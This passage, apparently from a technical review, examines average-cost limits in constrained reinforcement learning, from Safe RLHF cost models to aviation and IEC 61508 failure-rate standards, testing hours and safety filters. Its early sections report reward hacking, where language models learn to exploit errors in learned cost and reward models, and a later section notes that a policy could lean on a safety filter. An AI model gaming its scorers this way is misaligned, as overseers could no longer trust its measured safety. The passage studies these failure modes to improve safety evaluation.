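A collision either happens or doesn't, and people can check the count. The cost of an answer is an estimate by another neural network. Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly classified 85% to 96% of test answers as safe or harmful, and correctly ranked about 75% of pairs. The quantity that matters is

true average cost = measured average cost + average error of the cost model

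and training limits only the measured part.

The cost model's errors are unlikely to cancel out, because training favours errors in one direction. If the cost model mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the answer is not penalised, and if that answer also scores well for helpfulness, the language model learns to give more like it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation can lead models to systematically exploit small flaws in a learned score. A cost model may therefore be less accurate on the trained model's answers than on answers collected before training.

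Peng and colleagues' results show how much a safety rating can depend on the scorer. The cost model rated 91% of the answers from Safe RLHF's version of Alpaca as safe, while GPT-4 rated only 51% as safe. The different prompts may account for some of this gap. But the cost model also rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO on Alpaca, while GPT-4 rated SACPO safer. Both scorers ranked RePO first. GPT-4 can be wrong too, but its agreement makes that result more credible, because RePO was trained on the same cost model that later graded it.

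Larger tests do not solve this problem. Chittepu and colleagues' test could use a million prompts and still pass a harmful model, because the cost model that guided training also scores the test. Ji and colleagues also used one cost model to steer and evaluate InferenceGuard, so its 100% result means only that no answer exceeded the budget according to that model. Entesari and Fazlyab avoid a cost model by using known safe answers, but their measure has a different weakness. A model may become less likely to give one particular refusal simply because it now words its refusals differently.

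The labels used to train a cost model can be wrong too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

The difference from physical control is one of degree, because a robot's sensors can miss a collision and a program can check the costs of some language tasks exactly. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents a method that shortens a model's written reasoning while keeping its accuracy within a set tolerance of the original model's. An average limit suits this task well because a program compares each answer with the correct one, and a success on one exercise can reasonably offset a mistake on another.

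### Limits on the reward score

Reward models are fallible too, and training past a certain score makes the text worse. A constraint can reduce this damage. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call that score the "proxy point" and use it as the limit.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Instead of human judges, they used an average of several other measures of the text's quality and diversity.

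To find the proxy points, they trained the model to maximise one score at a time, with five runs for each. The evaluation first rose and then fell. The two scores are correlated, so the best level for one depends on the other. They therefore fitted a surface to the results of all ten runs and used its highest point as the pair of limits.

The most successful method then kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while holding both scores at their limits. Its multipliers can become negative, which lowers a score that goes too high. The method outperformed fixed weights chosen with the same number of trial runs, and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Limits 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

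The search takes ten trial runs and a final run of 128,000 steps each, or about 1.4 million steps in total. A version that needs less training adjusts the limits within a single run of 256,000 steps, checking the evaluation as it goes. It also performed well, though in one case it settled on a local optimum. Every version needs some access to the true evaluation, which in a real application could mean repeatedly paying people to rate new answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a reward model built from a language model, repeats the search several times and uses the most conservative point.

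These limits have a better basis than Safe RLHF's −3, because the researchers measured where the score stopped being useful. A developer could do something similar with a cost model by collecting new human judgements as the measured cost falls, and ceasing to rely on the score once it diverges from those judgements.

### Use in released models

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to provide guarantees for the final language model, the one a developer would release. It describes such guarantees as an open question. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also process images, using the same multiplier update.

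The Beaver models, from a group at Peking University rather than a commercial laboratory, are a documented case of released models trained under an average-cost limit. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is a less certain case. Chittepu and colleagues list it among systems that used a safety model as a constraint, but also describe it as combining two reward models heuristically. Dai and colleagues say its approach required people to adjust the weights by hand, which would make it closer to a fixed penalty than to a limit on expected cost.

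## When an average limit is unsuitable for safety-critical control

An average limit is easiest to object to when a single violation is catastrophic. If a fleet of delivery robots makes a million trips a year and its operator limits fatal collisions to an average of one per million trips, the operator is accepting an average of up to one fatal collision a year.

This is why Wagner and colleagues want a limit of zero for catastrophic failures. They accept average limits for soft constraints, such as resource consumption and wear. Their example of a soft constraint, a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out, is a borderline case, since saving electricity on one mission doesn't keep the battery from running out on another.

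### Tests a designer can apply

An average limit lets low costs in some episodes offset a high cost in another. It also allows trade-offs between people, and between small harms and large ones. A designer can check whether each trade-off makes sense for the cost in question.

A low-cost episode makes up for a high-cost one only if harm is proportional to cost. Suppose damage to a motor grows with the square of its heat cost. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode does 100 units of damage per episode. Another policy has a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes and zero in the rest, so its average cost is also 10, but its average damage is 0.1 × 100² = 1,000. If the designer knows how damage depends on heat, they can fix this by using damage as the cost.

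An average limit is unsuitable for irreversible harm when the loss can't be replaced, as when a person is killed in a collision. The same can be true of equipment. Suppose each trip has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. An operator with 1,000 robots loses about ten each time the whole fleet goes out, and can budget for replacements. Someone with one robot who can't afford another has an even chance of losing it within 69 trips, with no later trips to make up for the loss.

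The designer should also ask who bears the risk. If the fleet causes ten collisions a year, spread evenly over 10,000 residents, each resident has a 0.1% chance of being hit that year. If all ten happen on a street with 100 residents, each resident there has about a 10% chance. The fleet's average number of collisions is the same in both cases. A separate limit for each street would prevent this concentration, and the problem would still be an ordinary CMDP.

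Unbounded severity is harder to deal with. Suppose the probability of an accident costing at least k is 1/k, for every k from 1 upwards. The expected cost is then infinite, so no limit can be met. A designer who caps the recorded cost at M gets a finite average:

1 + ln M

The expected cost is 7.9 with a cap of 1,000 and 14.8 with a cap of a million, so whether the policy is feasible depends on the worst accident the designer thought to include. Real losses have an upper bound, but for a chemical plant beside a town, nobody may know it even to within a factor of ten.

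Finally, the average describes what will happen only if there are enough runs. If accidents are independent and the operator expects m of them across all runs, the actual number will usually be within 2√m of m, which is within 20% when m = 100. When m = 0.01, there will almost certainly be no accident, and a single accident would be a hundred times the expected number. An average limit is therefore easiest to verify when accidents are common, which is least acceptable if the accidents are catastrophic.

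### Failure rates in aviation

Wagner and colleagues' position is too strong if taken literally, because safety engineers do accept small rates of catastrophic failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures of aircraft systems by severity and gives each class its own maximum probability. These are the values in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to comply with the regulation:

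| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

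Each of these values is a limit on an average, and a CMDP could express any of them. In theory, they also permit some catastrophes. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure with a rate of exactly one in a billion per flight hour would happen 0.09 times on average. If the aircraft could fail catastrophically in a hundred different ways, each at that maximum rate, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine.

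The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators preparing to certify Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one per ten million hours for all systems together. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the target equally among them, giving one per billion hours for each. These estimates are rough, but anyone can examine and dispute them, whereas the customary limit of 25 in Safety Gym has no such derivation.

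In addition to its numerical limits, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. It makes narrow exceptions, such as for failures that any experienced person would agree could not happen, but manufacturers can't use probabilities to argue for that exception. A calculated rate of one in a billion is also insufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur. The FAA says the numerical limits are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because combining them with fail-safe design has worked acceptably in service.

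The FAA also restricts what a manufacturer may average over. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and causes a catastrophe on five landings in a billion. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the rate is 0.5 per billion hours, which would meet the target. But the FAA says that a risk confined to one phase of flight should meet the target in that phase, and it counts the landing as one hour. The rate is then five per billion hours, which is too high even with the factor of three that the FAA allows for imprecision.

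Similarly, the analysis should usually assume that the aircraft will encounter any weather it is designed to fly in, such as cloud or very low visibility at landing. A delivery robot held to this standard would have to meet its limit in fog, and couldn't use clear days to lower the average. The rule isn't absolute, since the FAA also lists accepted probabilities that manufacturers may use for various conditions.

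The limit also affects the design differently in a CMDP. A manufacturer may save money or weight by building only to the required standard, but a component failure doesn't make the flight more profitable. In a CMDP, the risky action itself may earn reward, in which case training favors policies that use up the allowance.

### Failure rates in industrial control

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, such as emergency shutdown systems in factories. It starts from a tolerable risk, which IEC (2022) defines as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Engineers compare this tolerable risk with the risk the equipment would pose without protection, and the difference determines how reliable the protection must be.

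In IEC's example, an unprotected machine would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 cuts this to one death in about 800 years. The standard groups these factors into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers reductions of more than 10 and up to 100, and the range is ten times higher at each further level, reaching 100,000 at level 4.

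The requirement also specifies what the protection must do. Another of IEC's examples requires a valve to open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, with a risk reduction of 150. An inspector can test whether the valve opens in time at that pressure without knowing anything about accident rates. A limit on expected cost restricts how often things go wrong, but doesn't specify what the policy must do to stay within the limit.

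The standard's numerical targets apply only to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, according to the glossary of the software company itemis. Faults in software or in the specification are systematic, meaning the same conditions reproduce the same failure, and engineers can't assign them a meaningful probability. For these faults, the standard sets requirements for how people specify, build and check the system, which become stricter at higher levels.

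Neural networks are software, so a learned policy can make the same error whenever the same conditions recur. A policy that mistakes a white van for open sky may do so every time it meets that van in that light. Its accident rate then depends on how often the situation arises, and can change suddenly if a company with white vans moves into the area. A low average cost in testing is still evidence, but it reflects both the policy and the test environment.

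Mistakes in the specification cause many incidents involving control systems. IEC cites a study of 34 such incidents by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, and design and implementation in another 15%. In a CMDP, the cost function is part of the specification. If it leaves out a hazard, a trained policy can meet the limit and still be dangerous.

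The next edition of the standard will introduce requirements for the independence of safety assurance, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. It will also clarify the standard's scope regarding artificial intelligence. Voting closed in November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

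The mathematics of a CMDP would allow an operator to work in the same way, by deriving the limit from a tolerable accident rate, dividing it among hazards, justifying the assumptions and hiring an outside assessor. In most CMDP research, however, the limit is a training setting that nobody has to defend. The comparison with aviation therefore supports using small positive rates in general, but not the particular limits that researchers use.

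### How much testing a small rate needs

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate r per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs this probability to be at most 5%, so

T ≥ 3.0 / r

For a rate of one in a million hours, that is three million hours without a failure.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 machines running day and night |
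|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the time needed to demonstrate a rate of one failure per million hours rises to about 4.7 million hours. A system whose true failure rate is only slightly below the limit is also unlikely to pass. A system with half the limit's failure rate has a 22% chance of completing three million hours without a failure, and one with a tenth of the limit's rate has a 74% chance.

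These hours apply to one policy in one environment. If the operator retrains the policy, the old hours don't establish the new policy's failure rate, unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter. A simulator can run far more hours, but those hours measure only how often the policy fails in the simulator. If the operator updates the policy every month, directly demonstrating a rate of one in a million would take more than 4,000 machines doing nothing but testing.

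Aircraft makers can't test for three billion hours either, so they build the figure up from parts. The FAA gives an example with two failures that are catastrophic only in combination. One of them is latent, meaning that nobody notices when it happens. If the chance that the latent failure is already present is at most 1 in 1,000, and the other failure happens about once in a million hours, the combined rate is

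0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. About 3,000 inspections that find the first part working and three million failure-free hours for the second would support these two numbers. Across a whole fleet, that is achievable.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A fire, a power cut or a maintenance error can disable both parts at once, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for such common causes. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the guidance, earlier regulations didn't prevent an aircraft from being certified even if a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophic accident.

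A low failure rate is much harder to achieve this way with a learned policy. Two copies of the same network make the same mistakes, so running both doesn't reduce the failure rate. Two networks trained separately on the same data may still share many errors, so multiplying their failure rates could underestimate the combined rate by orders of magnitude. Multiplying is more credible when the second system works on a different principle, such as a simple braking rule that uses its own distance sensor.

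### Driverless cars: rates and rules

A specific failure can lead a regulator to restrict driverless cars even when their average safety record is good. Suppose a company's cars have driven 300 million miles with 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Several of the cars then drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction. Nobody is hurt, but the regulator bars the cars from freeways.

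The incidents don't change the number of injuries. The regulator is enforcing something closer to a rule that a car must not drive into a closed road. Such a rule lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt. It also covers a situation that is too rare to have much effect on an average over 300 million miles but may endanger road workers on foot.

One argument against the ban is that it could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Whether it does depends on how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways, so both sides need a rate for freeways rather than the headline average over all roads.

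Data from 300 million miles of driving is enough to measure the rate of injury crashes if they are fairly common, but it is less informative about deaths, which are rarer. Even with no fatal crashes, the data would show with 95% confidence only that the fatal crash rate was below about one per 100 million miles.

The example is about how a regulator judges cars already on the road, and it applies whether or not the company trained them in a CMDP.

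### Where an average limit fits

Energy use passes all the tests if the concern is the electricity bill. The operator pays for every trip, no trip can use more than a full battery, and there are thousands of trips. Wear on tyres and gears also passes, as long as inspections catch a worn part before it breaks.

Suppose a company promises that 99.9% of requests to its website will succeed. With ten million requests a month, it has an error budget of 10,000 failures. One failure does little harm, since the user can usually reload the page. But the average would be a poor measure if all 10,000 failures hit the same customer, or if some of the requests were emergency calls.

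Gan and Mandal point out that companies monitor these budgets continuously. When a service has used up its budget, the engineers may stop releasing new features and work on reliability instead. The budget therefore applies to failures that have already happened. Gan and Mandal warn that a limit on the number of failures expected at the start would let a service enter a congested state from which many failures are likely. An operator who trains a policy under an average limit would benefit from adding this kind of monitoring after deployment.

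### Combining an average limit with a safety filter

Many machines have costs of both kinds. The delivery robot uses electricity, wears out its wheels and sometimes arrives late, and it can also hit someone. The designer can train the policy under average limits on the first three and leave collisions to a safety filter, which overrides any action that would take the robot outside its safe set. Wagner and colleagues recommend such a safeguard even for their own algorithm, which is designed for zero violations, because it didn't reach near-perfect safety on the harder tasks.

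The policy should train with the filter switched on. Suppose the robot uses 38 watt-hours per trip in training, within a limit of 40. If the filter intervenes on a fifth of real trips, and each intervention adds a detour costing 15 watt-hours, the average becomes

38 + 0.2 × 15 = 41

and the policy breaks its limit because of a component that wasn't there when it learned.

The number of interventions is itself a good candidate for an average limit. An intervention isn't an accident, it happens often enough to measure, and it matters because the filter sometimes fails. If the policy needs the filter once every ten hours on average, and the filter fails independently on one occasion in 1,000, the accident rate is

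0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per hour

or one in 10,000 hours. A thousand hours of driving would give about 100 interventions, enough to estimate how often the policy needs the filter. Testers could check the filter separately with about 3,000 staged obstacles, if the staged obstacles resemble real ones. Without a limit on interventions, a policy might learn to drive straight at obstacles and let the filter do the braking, which would raise the accident rate even though the filter itself hadn't changed.

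This calculation has the same weakness as the one for aircraft. If the policy and the filter use the same camera, mud on the lens can cause a dangerous action and also stop the filter from detecting it. The two numbers can be multiplied only if the filter has its own sensor.

Many industries have long separated protection from normal control. IEC's list of typical safety systems includes emergency shutdown systems, devices that stop a crane from lifting too much, and motor drives that restrict speed. These systems protect people regardless of the ordinary controller's objective. Replacing that controller with a learned policy is a newer idea.

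Bloor and colleagues describe a design of this kind for chemical plants. A reinforcement learning agent sets an economically efficient schedule, such as how much to produce when electricity is cheap, and a model predictive controller below it keeps the process within its constraints. This controller uses a model of the plant to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. A bad schedule can still lose money, but it can endanger the plant only if the lower controller fails to correct it.

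*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two layers for motorway driving but divides the work differently. Its predictive controller has to plan quickly, so it searches only near its previous plan and can miss a better one, such as overtaking on the other side. A policy trained in a CMDP proposes a new trajectory as a starting point, and the controller improves it subject to collision constraints. In simulation, the combination was safer and performed better than either method alone.

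Here both layers deal with collisions, but neither guarantees that they won't happen. The policy's cost depends on distance and closing speed, and it can fall to −0.1 on a safe step, so safe steps can slightly offset unsafe ones. Fischer and colleagues allow this to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. The controller's collision constraints also have slack variables, which let it break a constraint at a penalty. Without them, the controller would have no plan when every option breaks a constraint, and a car at speed needs one. But the slack also reduces the constraint to a fixed penalty in the situations where the constraint matters most.

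Both designs come from research, and neither has an accident record from a working plant or a car on the road. A filter may not be possible for some systems, because it needs a known way to stay safe from the current state. A doctor adjusting a drug dose may have no safe fallback, since too much and too little can both do irreversible harm. The designer then has to accept some rate of serious failure and justify it, as aircraft makers do.
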